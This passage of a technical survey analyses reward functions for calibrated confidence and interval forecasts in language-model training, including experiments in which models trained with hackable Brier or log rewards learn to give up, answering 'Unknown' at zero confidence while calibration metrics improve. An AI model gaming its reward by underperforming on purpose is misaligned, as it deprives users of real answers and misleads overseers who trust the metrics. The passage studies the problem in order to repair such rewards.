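| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

As the model's belief increases, the rewards under Brier-2 and Log-1 fall and then rise. Brier-2 is lowest at a belief of 0.25 and Log-1 at about 0.27. Below those points, a slight improvement in the model's chances lowers its reward. Between the lowest point and the break-even point, a slight improvement raises the reward, but the model would get a higher reward by giving up altogether.

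Tan and colleagues turn this into a general test that also covers schemes where the bonus for a right answer depends on the stated confidence. They call a scheme *non-hackable* if it has three properties. First, as stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong one falls. Second, reporting confidence honestly earns the highest expected reward. Third, that expected reward rises with the chance of being right, so the model always gains by doing its best to answer correctly.

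Any dip in the honest payoff breaks the third property, because a capable model can always imitate a less capable one. Under Brier-2, a model with a 25% chance on each question earns −0.125 for honest effort. If it tries on only 40% of the questions, writes gibberish on the rest and states 10% every time, it is right 10% of the time and earns −0.08. (Writing gibberish every time, with confidence 0, is better still.)

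With $f$ and $g$ as the rewards for right and wrong answers, the three properties reduce to conditions that a developer can check on paper:

- The two ratios in the earlier test for honest reporting, $f'(q)/(1-q)$ and $-g'(q)/q$, are equal at every confidence level.
- Their common value $H(q)$ is never negative. If it is always positive, all three properties hold strictly.
- At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

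Only the last of these is new. It requires that a model that states 0% confidence score at least as well when its answer is right as when it is wrong. Checking this at zero is enough, because $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so the gap between them is smallest there.

A right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ under Brier-$k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the weight $k$ must not exceed 1. RLCR just passes, because its weight is exactly 1. The Brier score without a bonus fails because a right answer at zero confidence loses a full point, and any logarithmic scheme fails because the penalty is infinite. A reward for correctness alone passes only in the weak sense, because it doesn't encourage an honest report.

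### Hackable rewards in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on HotpotQA, a modified version of it, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. In the modified version, easy questions keep both relevant sources, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory. They sampled 16 responses to each test question.

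| Accuracy on | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
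| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, all | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On DeepMath, both hackable rewards destroyed the model's ability to answer. On modified HotpotQA, Brier-2 reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. Log-1, which has a higher break-even point, caused a larger drop at every level of difficulty. Both rewards did little harm on BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA.

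Average accuracy partly explains the difference. Under training on correctness alone, it was 67% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, just above both break-even points, but 42% on each of the other two sets, below both. If a model can't tell which questions it will get right, its average accuracy determines whether trying earns more reward than giving up. But average accuracy can't fully explain the difference. The model began its reinforcement learning on BigMath at only 25% accuracy, where giving up earns more, and still improved enough for trying to earn more. It also kept most of its accuracy on the hard BigMath problems, where its average was far below one half. Perhaps the 32% it solved are mostly problems that it solves reliably, so it gains nothing by giving up on them. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

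Results from the other models were also mixed. Qwen3-4B behaved much as expected on modified HotpotQA, where its accuracy on hard questions was 21% after training on correctness alone, 14% with Brier-2 and 11% with Log-1. But its accuracy didn't collapse on DeepMath, where it reached 69% with Brier-2 and 79% with Log-1, compared with 45% for correctness alone. Badly formatted output was common in these DeepMath runs, which makes the comparison less reliable. Gemma 4 E2B, trained only on modified HotpotQA, kept its accuracy under Log-1 (42%, against 40% for correctness alone) but lost accuracy under Brier-2 (30%), the reverse of the pattern predicted from the break-even points.

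Damani and colleagues also found that the logarithmic score is harmful only in some cases. They built a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or answers "−1" with confidence 0. Trained with a correctness bonus and a logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer "−1" nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. Trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

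When they trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic penalty, they saw no sign of hacking. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But that test supplied both relevant paragraphs for every question, so it left out the questions where giving up would have increased the reward most. Somewhat more reassuringly, accuracy on the six other datasets, some of them very hard, was 53.6%, about the same as after training on correctness alone.

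### Why the damage is easy to miss

Hacking improves the usual measures of calibration. On modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.064 after training with Brier-1, 0.041 with Brier-2 and 0.024 with Log-1. The average Brier score improved in the same order, from 0.20 to 0.12 to 0.04. A developer who chose among these three models by calibration alone would pick the Log-1 model, which answers 9.5% of questions correctly.

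Watching overall accuracy during training wouldn't necessarily help either. Tan and colleagues warn that it can rise while a model gives up on a subset of questions, and their Brier-2 run on modified HotpotQA comes close to an example. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on easy questions rose from 44% to 53%, while accuracy on hard ones fell from 12% to 10%. Overall accuracy still rose from 27.9% to 28.6%, which on its own would suggest that the run learned little but did no harm. The full shortfall shows only in comparison with the correctness-only run, which reached 42% overall.

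By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues had another language model label which of Qwen3-4B's responses declined to answer. On hard questions from modified HotpotQA, it labeled 27% of responses as declining before training, 53% after training with Brier-2 and 66% after training with Log-1.

### Repairing the reward

For squared error, the repair is to keep the weight at or below 1. The logarithmic score needs two changes together: a floor under the stated confidence and a smaller weight. With a floor $\varepsilon$, the check at zero moves to the floor, and a right answer there earns at least as much as a wrong one if

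$$1 + k\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \ge 0.$$

Tan and colleagues had their models state a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With that minimum probability, the weight can be at most $1/\ln 201$, or about 0.19, and they used $1/\ln 202$, which is just below it. With this weight, the hacking disappeared. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.3% on DeepMath, compared with zero under Log-1, and 20.9% on the hard questions of modified HotpotQA.

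The floor alone would not have been enough. The Log-1 runs had the same floor, and at a stated 0%, a right answer still scored 4.3 points lower than a wrong one. To make weight 1 safe, a developer would have to raise the floor to about 0.27, and the model could then never report that an answer was probably hopeless.

A smaller weight also reduces how much reward the agent loses by misreporting. The repaired logarithmic reward gave slightly worse calibration than Brier-1 on all four sets. On modified HotpotQA, for example, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for Brier-1.

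A reward that passes the test may still give only a weak incentive to try. Under RLCR, an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns an average of 0.01 more than giving up, compared with 0.10 more under a reward for correctness alone. This may be why Qwen3-4B, which declined 27% of the hard questions before training, still declined 25% after training with Brier-1, but only 6% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy on those questions was 18.9% with Brier-1 and 21.3% with correctness alone. Lowering the weight on the Brier term from 1 to $k = 0.5$ would restore some of the incentive, making the same attempt worth 0.055.

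Developers who want a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong can set the break-even point at a threshold $t$ by using a Brier weight of $1/(1-t)$. With a weight of 1.25, giving up earns more reward than answering honestly when the model's belief is below 0.2. Tan and colleagues give a recipe that turns any strictly non-hackable scheme into one that is hackable only below a chosen belief. That belief is where the expected reward for honesty is lowest, and the break-even point is higher. If the starting scheme is Brier-1, the break-even point is twice the chosen belief, so a developer who chooses 0.25 gets a model that maximizes its reward by giving up below 0.5.

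### Proper rewards that still lean one way

Non-hackable rewards all make the honest report the best one, but they differ in how much a misreport lowers the expected reward. Under Brier-1, the reduction is the square of the gap between the report and the belief, in either direction. Tan and colleagues also tested a "Brier-log hybrid", which gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. For a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. They say such a reward has *underconfidence bias*, because overstating confidence lowers the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount.

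The bias would make no difference to an agent that always gave the report with the highest expected reward. A model's uncertainty about its chance of being right isn't enough to make the bias matter, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it is. A model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80% does best to report 70% under any strictly proper reward, because the expected reward for any report depends only on the average chance.

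The hybrid reward favors underreporting when a model's reports are inexact. Suppose a model's belief is 0.7, and the number it writes lands 0.2 above or 0.2 below its target, equally often. The best target is 0.7 under Brier-1 but 0.6 under the hybrid, because the hybrid penalizes reports that are too high more than reports that are too low. A model whose training stops before its reports have settled could end up underreporting for much the same reason.

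To test this, Tan and colleagues arranged rewards along a spectrum. The reward for correctness alone is at one end, the hybrid is at the other, and Brier-1 is in the middle. Two families with an adjustable constant $k$ lie between these points. In "Overconfidence-$k$", the weight $H(q)$ is proportional to $1/(1/k + q)$, so errors at low confidence are penalized most. In "Underconfidence-$k$", it is proportional to $1/(1/k + 1 - q)$, so errors at high confidence are penalized most. A larger $k$ makes the weighting more lopsided in both families.

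The table shows how much reward an agent with a belief of 0.7 loses by stating a confidence 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, and then the average confidence minus accuracy after training. Positive numbers in the last three columns mean overclaiming.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | Qwen2.5-3B, modified HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
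| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Overclaiming tends to shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, as Tan and colleagues predicted. But most of the change comes in the first few rows, where the rewards differ in strength as well as balance. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes overclaiming by 0.2 about a tenth as much as Brier-1 does. The models also started out far too confident. Before reinforcement learning on BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence was 70 points above its accuracy. A weak penalty might have failed to lower their confidence enough, whether or not it was lopsided.

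From Brier-1 downwards, where the penalties are substantial, the differences are small and don't always match the predictions. Qwen3-4B overclaimed slightly more with the hybrid than with Brier-1. Qwen2.5-3B had its lowest accuracy on DeepMath with the hybrid, at 26% compared with 41% for Brier-1, even though the hybrid meets all the conditions for a non-hackable reward. When the chance of success is low, the hybrid's reward for honest reporting is only about half that of Brier-1, so a model has even less reason to attempt a hard problem.

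## Scoring quantiles and intervals so that honest bounds pay best

All the rewards so far score statements about yes-or-no questions, usually whether an answer is right. When a question asks for a quantity, such as how long a repair will take, a model can express its uncertainty as a range. The developer then needs a score under which the model does best by reporting honest bounds. Such scores exist for only some kinds of range.

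### Quantiles and the pinball loss

The *$\tau$-quantile* of a belief about a quantity is the value that the quantity has probability $\tau$ of being at or below. If a model thinks a repair is 95% likely to take at most eight hours, its 0.95-quantile is eight hours. The 0.5-quantile is the median.

The *pinball loss* scores a reported quantile $x$ once the true value $y$ is known:

$$
L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x,\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}
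$$

Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. For the 0.95-quantile, each hour the repair runs past the reported value adds 0.95 to the score, and each hour it finishes early adds 0.05.

To find the best report, let $F(x)$ be the probability, according to the belief, that the quantity is at most $x$. Raising the report slightly costs $1-\tau$ per unit when the truth lies below it and saves $\tau$ per unit when the truth lies above. The slope of the average loss is therefore

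$$(1-\tau)\,F(x) - \tau\,\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr) = F(x) - \tau.$$

This is negative below the $\tau$-quantile and positive above it, so the quantile itself has the lowest average loss.

With $\tau = 0.5$, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Absolute error pushed stated confidence to 0 or 1, but it works well for a repair time because the median repair time is informative.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) generalizes the loss by replacing $x$ and $y$ with $g(x)$ and $g(y)$, for any increasing function $g$. For example, taking logarithms of positive quantities changes the size of the penalties but not the best report.

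### The Winkler interval score

An *equal-tailed* 90% interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile, which leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. In general, $\alpha$ is the total chance of a miss, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds. A developer can score the interval by adding the pinball losses of its two bounds.

If the truth lies inside, the losses are $\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)$ and $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)$, which add up to $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)$. Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ leaves just the width. If the truth lies below the interval, the same sum comes to the width plus $\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)$, and a miss above works the same way. The result is the *Winkler interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972:

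$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the truth falls outside}).$$

For a 90% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 20. Suppose a model says "40 to 60 hours".

| True value | Width | Penalty for the miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 61 | 20 | 20 × 1 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 × 10 | 220 |

Missing a 20-hour interval by one hour doubles the score. But a narrow interval that just misses the truth can still get a better (lower) score than a wide one that contains it. If the truth is 57, the interval from 54 to 56 scores 22, while the interval from 30 to 70 scores 40.

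People find proper interval scores confusing. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, tested scoring systems for an app that trains forecasters and reports that users expect to gain points whenever the truth falls inside their interval. Greenberg is willing to give up properness for a score that people can understand. That argument barely applies to reinforcement learning, because a model doesn't need to understand its score.

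Quantities on different scales pose a more practical problem. The Winkler score is in the units of the question, so an interval for a city's population can outweigh hundreds of intervals for repair times. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) solve this in *QuantSightBench*, a test of how well language models forecast quantities, by taking logarithms of the bounds and the truth. The intervals from 100 to 200 and from 1 million to 2 million then have the same width, and the honest quantiles are still the best report. They suggest using this score as a reward for training forecasters. Dividing each score by the true value would also even out the scales, but small outcomes would then count for more, so the bounds that score best would be too low.

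### The wrong multiplier

Suppose a developer replaces $2/\alpha$ with some other multiplier $c$. Raising the upper bound slightly widens the interval by the same amount, but reduces the penalty for missing by $c$ times that amount if the true value lies above the bound. Raising the bound is therefore worthwhile as long as the true value has more than a $1/c$ chance of lying above it. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower bound, so the best interval leaves probability $1/c$ in each tail and covers the true value with probability $1 - 2/c$.

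A "90%" interval needs $c = 20$. With $c = 5$, the best interval leaves 20% in each tail and covers only 60%. For a normally distributed belief, it extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.64. With $c = 2$ or less, the best interval shrinks to a single point.

The table gives the average score for a normal belief with a standard deviation of 1.

| Interval | Coverage | $c = 5$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 20$ |
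|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.84 | 60% | **2.80** | 3.92 | 6.15 |
| ±1.28 | 80% | 3.04 | **3.51** | 4.46 |
| ±1.64 | 90% | 3.50 | 3.71 | **4.13** |
| ±1.96 | 95% | 4.01 | 4.11 | 4.30 |

With $c = 5$, an agent can lower its average score by a fifth (lower is better) by reporting its 60% interval as its "90%" interval. Small errors in the formula also change which interval scores best. Writing $1/\alpha$ instead of $2/\alpha$ for a 90% interval gives $c = 10$, which rewards an 80% interval. Asking for 99% intervals but keeping the multiplier of 20 produces 90% intervals, since 99% needs a multiplier of 200.

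Even with the right multiplier, small departures from the honest report are penalized only slightly, as they are under the Brier score. Reporting an 80% interval instead of the honest 90% one worsens the score by only 8%.

Capping the penalty also favours narrow intervals. Suppose the penalty for a miss is 20 per standard deviation, capped at 5. Widening the interval slightly then reduces the penalty only if the truth lies less than a quarter of a standard deviation outside it, because any worse miss is still penalised by 5. The best interval is about ±1.05 standard deviations, which covers 71%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a related case from a US flu-forecasting contest, where the organisers cut off the logarithmic score at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, which made the score improper.

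Low coverage alone doesn't show that a reward is faulty. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several small models for intervals on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The "99%" intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 larger models a search tool and 1,000 forecasting questions. The "90%" intervals contained the answer between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. An agent trained with $c = 5$ would have about the same coverage as DeepSeek, but so could an honest agent whose beliefs were too narrow.

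The wording of the prompt explains part of the shortfall. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 67%. The questions were the same, so the models presumably knew about as much either way and only chose narrower bounds. Most of the gap to 90% remained even when the prompt gave the level.

### Which intervals a score can elicit

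A property of a belief is *elicitable* if some score makes its true value the unique best report. As Brehmer and Gneiting explain, the equal-tailed interval is elicitable because it is a pair of quantiles, each with its own pinball loss. They also show that the Winkler score is the natural choice because, among scores built from two quantile losses, it is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when every number shifts by the same amount.

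An honest agent can have coverage well above the stated level on questions about small counts. In one of their examples, a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all qualify as equal-tailed 80% intervals, and each has an average Winkler score of 3, but their actual coverage ranges from 80% to 100%.

A request for "a 90% interval" is ambiguous even for continuous quantities. If a model thinks a value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, every stretch of length 0.9 within that range is a 90% interval. No score can give its best expected value to all the intervals with exactly the required coverage and to no others. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) proves the same for intervals with at least the required coverage. A developer who uses the Winkler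 score is asking for the interval that leaves 5% probability on each side, whether or not the prompt says so.

Asking for the narrowest 90% interval would remove the ambiguity. This works with the Winkler score if the belief is symmetric with a single peak, because the narrowest interval is then also the equal-tailed one. For a lopsided belief, the two differ. Suppose a model expects to wait an hour on average and thinks the wait is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted (an exponential distribution). Its narrowest 90% interval is 0 to 2.30 hours, and its equal-tailed one is 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The Winkler score, where lower is better, averages 4.30 for the narrowest interval and 3.97 for the equal-tailed one, so training with it would teach the model to report the equal-tailed interval even when asked for the narrowest.

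Switching to a different score doesn't help in general. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the narrowest interval isn't elicitable for several broad classes of belief. An example adapted from their paper gives the intuition.

- Under the first belief, the repair has a 90% chance of taking between 0 and 1 hour and a 10% chance of taking between 2 and 5 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. The narrowest 90% interval is 0 to 1.
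- Under the second belief, the 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 2 hours instead. The narrowest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

Now suppose the model holds the first belief but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the second is right. The interval from 0 to 1 then covers just under 90%. The narrowest interval that covers 90% is 0 to 2, so a tiny change in the belief has doubled the interval's width.

An average score can't jump in this way. If a score elicited the narrowest interval, then under the first belief "0 to 1" would have a better average than "0 to 2" by some margin. A one-in-a-million doubt changes both averages by about one part in a million, so a small enough doubt leaves "0 to 1" with the better average even though "0 to 2" is now the correct answer.

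This proof relies on beliefs with gaps, such as zero probability between 1 and 2 hours. Brehmer and Gneiting's separate proof for counts needs only beliefs with a single peak. They leave open whether any score works for mixtures of normal distributions, which have no gaps.

In one method from Epstein and colleagues, the interval doesn't match the score. The method reads GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for each possible answer, collects the most probable answers until their total probability reaches the target level, and takes the range they span. The researchers then score this range with the Winkler formula, which favours equal tails. For 90% intervals, coverage improved from 63% to 85%, but the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. The mismatch may have contributed to the worse score, and intervals that were too wide may have too, but the reported figures don't separate the two effects.

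A developer who wants narrow intervals can fix the width instead of the coverage. A reward of 1 if the interval contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't then elicits the *modal interval*, which is the interval of that width most likely to contain the truth. To learn its coverage as well, the developer could have the model state its confidence that the interval contains the truth and use the RLCR reward, treating the interval as the answer.

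For ordinary 90% intervals, it is simpler to ask explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles and use the Winkler score, which ties the bounds to those probabilities. Rewards that only add a bonus when the interval contains the true value and subtract its width don't tie the bounds to fixed probabilities.

### Scoring many intervals at once

A single interval says little about the rest of a belief. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, and asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues explain how to combine these into one *weighted interval score*. With median $m$ and $K$ intervals, it is

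$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 50 and a single 90% interval of 40 to 60, and the truth is 61. The median is off by 11 and the interval scores 40, so the weighted score is (5.5 + 0.05 × 40)/1.5 = 5.

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the Winkler score, so the total is twice the average pinball loss over the median and all the bounds, 23 quantiles in the Hub's case. The honest quantile is the best report for every term, so the whole score is proper, and it would stay proper with other non-negative weights. But the weight has to multiply the entire interval score. If a programmer applied it only to the width, the penalty for a miss at the 90% level would be 400 times the penalty for width instead of 20 times, and the best "90%" interval would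 cover 99.5%.

With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted score approaches the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares a full forecast distribution with the outcome. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the "de facto standard" in its field.

Roger Cooke, who studies how to combine expert judgements, objects to these scores. Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, considers a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. These are the average Winkler scores for several reports:

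| Interval | Claimed coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 |
| exactly 0.5 | 40% | 0.83 |
| exactly 0.5 | 90% | 5.00 |

The first two rows have the same width and coverage but different scores, again because equal tails score better. The fifth row is more troubling because a forecaster who claims a 40% chance of hitting a single point, when the true chance is zero, scores better than one who gives an honest 90% interval.

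Cooke concedes that requiring 90% intervals "blocks" the example, since the single point then scores 5. The Forecast Hub fixes its levels, so its forecasters can't exploit this. But a reward that let a model choose its own confidence level would have this problem. For this quantity, an honest central interval has an average score of $1-\alpha/2$, so the model would do best to claim as little coverage as possible. Multiplying by the weight $\alpha/2$ would reverse the incentive and favour claims of nearly 100%. As with confidence reward hacking, the score is proper for each level but doesn't make different levels comparable.

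Cooke also argues that rewarding honesty isn't the same as rewarding quality. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two imaginary rain forecasters who use the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days when the forecast is below 50% and on 99% of the days when it is above. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.34 and the badly calibrated one scores 0.18.

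This warning is reasonable for anyone who ranks forecasters by a single number, but it matters less for training, which compares different reports from the same model. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and would have scored 0.02 by reporting "1%" and "99%", so the misreporting accounts for nearly all of the 0.18.

The same reply covers an example in Cooke's *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (2022). For a quantity spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who rules out everything above 0.7 gets the same average CRPS, 0.197, as one who also rules out everything below 0.3, although the second rules out twice as many of the true values. But the honest forecast scores better, at 0.167, so a model trained on this score would have a reason to abandon either mistake.

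## Interval rewards that pay for narrow, wide or random bounds

The Winkler score penalises a miss more heavily the further the truth is from the interval, at a rate set by the requested coverage level. Simpler rewards depend only on whether the interval contains the truth, and they favour very different bounds.

The simplest interval reward gives 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't, so widening an interval never lowers the reward. As Qin and Andriushchenko note, a model that always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" has perfect coverage. A developer who wants 90% intervals could instead penalise any gap between 90% and the coverage of a whole batch. But a model could meet that target, whatever the questions are, by giving an infinite interval nine times in ten and an obviously wrong one the tenth time.

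### A point for a hit, minus a price for width

The obvious remedy is to charge for width:

$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}\{l \le y \le u\} - \lambda\,(u-l).$$

The first term is 1 if the interval contains the true value $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of width. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per hour, a four-hour interval scores 0.6 if it contains $y$ and −0.4 if it doesn't.

Moving a bound slightly outwards raises the chance of a hit by the belief's *density* there (its probability per unit) times the distance moved. It also raises the width penalty by $\lambda$ times that distance. Widening therefore increases the expected reward as long as the density at the bound exceeds $\lambda$. For a belief with a single peak, the interval with the highest expected reward contains the values whose density is above $\lambda$, regardless of the confidence level specified in the prompt.

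For a normal belief with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best interval extends on either side of the mean by

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\bigl(\lambda\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr)}.$$

If $\lambda\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$ is 1 or more, the probability density never exceeds $\lambda$, so widening the interval never raises the expected reward and the best report is a single point. The table compares the best report with the honest 90% interval for $\lambda = 0.1$.

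| Standard deviation | Honest 90% width | Average reward | Best-paying width | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.57 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 76% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9.9 | −0.09 | 4.5 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 13.2 | −0.42 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

A developer who tested only questions with a standard deviation of 1 would miss the problem with this width penalty. As the standard deviation rises, the best interval widens until the standard deviation reaches about 2.4, then narrows. At 4, the agent does best to name a single number, so the reward teaches it to overclaim on hard questions. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of confidence would mistake the most uncertain agent for the most confident. The reward also teaches hedging on easy questions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the best "90%" interval covers 99%.

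The best report switches more sharply when the belief is uniform. If a repair is equally likely to end at any moment in a nine-hour window, the density is 0.11 per hour and the best report is the whole window. Lengthening the window to eleven hours lowers the density to 0.09 per hour, and the best report becomes a single point.

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) described this problem in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*. They wrote that work on choosing intervals usually relied on a linear combination of volume and coverage, and that this could make the optimal rules behave paradoxically. They studied Student's t, the distribution behind the standard interval for an average when the spread has to be estimated from the data. The width of that interval is proportional to the estimated spread, so noisy data sometimes make it very wide. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an interval wider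 than 10 has a negative reward even when it contains the truth, and replacing it with a single point always raises the reward. A statistician maximizing this reward would therefore report the average as if it were known exactly when the data are noisiest.

Lowering the penalty on width only moves the point at which this happens. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) work out when the honest interval beats a single point for a normally distributed belief. For 90% intervals and $\lambda = 0.1$, the standard deviation must be below about 2.7. They also study general smooth losses that depend only on the width and on whether the interval contains the truth. Under these losses, the best interval has equal density at both ends, as the shortest interval for a given coverage does, but its coverage depends on the constants in the formula and on the belief.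 To get 90% coverage, the developer would have to know the distribution already, and might have to change the constants from question to question.

The width penalty also depends on the units. A penalty of 0.1 per hour equals 2.4 per day, so using one $\lambda$ for a training set that mixes hours, days and city populations would reward giving the whole range on some questions and a single point on others.

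### Changing the charge for width

One way to remove the units is to penalize the logarithm of the interval's width. Askanazi and colleagues point out that this creates an incentive to report zero width, since the logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the width approaches zero.

Another option is to divide the penalty on width by the standard deviation. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (2009) traces the linear penalty to a 1976 paper by Faith and describes a 2008 version with this change. For a normal belief, a penalty of $0.103/\sigma$ per unit of width makes the 90% interval best at every level of uncertainty. But the developer needs to get $\sigma$ from somewhere other than the model, because a model that supplied its own $\sigma$ could remove almost all of the penalty by stating an enormous value.

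Casella and colleagues proposed a penalty of $w/(w+\lambda)$ for an interval of width $w$. This penalty never reaches 1, so a very wide interval can still be worthwhile. It prevents the collapse to a point but overcorrects. For a normal belief, the best interval covers at least 94% whatever the value of $\lambda$, so a developer who wanted 90% intervals could not get them. Coverage is close to 100% when the belief is either very sharp or very broad.

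In 2015, Schlag and van der Weele proposed a rule that gives a reward only when the interval contains the true value, and a smaller one for wider intervals. In its simplest form, an interval that contains the true value scores 1 minus its share of the possible range. The probability covered by the best interval still varies with the agent's belief. If the range is ten hours, an agent that thinks every time in it equally likely does best with a five-hour interval, which covers 50% of the probability. The best interval covers 87% for an agent with a normal belief centred in the range and a standard deviation of one hour.

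A 2008 loss by Rice, Lumley and Szpiro comes closer because it uses the distance between the truth $y$ and the interval's midpoint $m$ instead of whether the interval hit. With half-width $h$, the loss is $\lambda h + (y-m)^2/h$, where lower is better. The best report is the belief's mean plus or minus its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the interval widens in proportion to the uncertainty. With $\lambda = 0.37$, it covers 90% for a normal belief, about 93% for an exponential one and 95% for a flat one. These errors are much smaller than those of any hit-based charge, but the loss still elicits a multiple of the standard deviation rather than a 90% interval as such.

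Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to give whole distributions, for which proper scores are readily available. The problem they find with intervals doesn't arise when the prompt specifies the quantiles.

### Coverage and width averaged over a batch

Engineers who forecast electricity load, prices and wind power have used a score that combines average width with average coverage. For 90% intervals, this *coverage width-based criterion* (CWC) is

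$$\text{CWC} = \bar w\,\Bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}\{b<0.9\}\;e^{\eta(0.9-b)}\Bigr),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average width, $b$ is the share of intervals that contain the truth, and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Lower is better. If coverage reaches 90%, the score is just the average width, and if it falls short, the score rises steeply.

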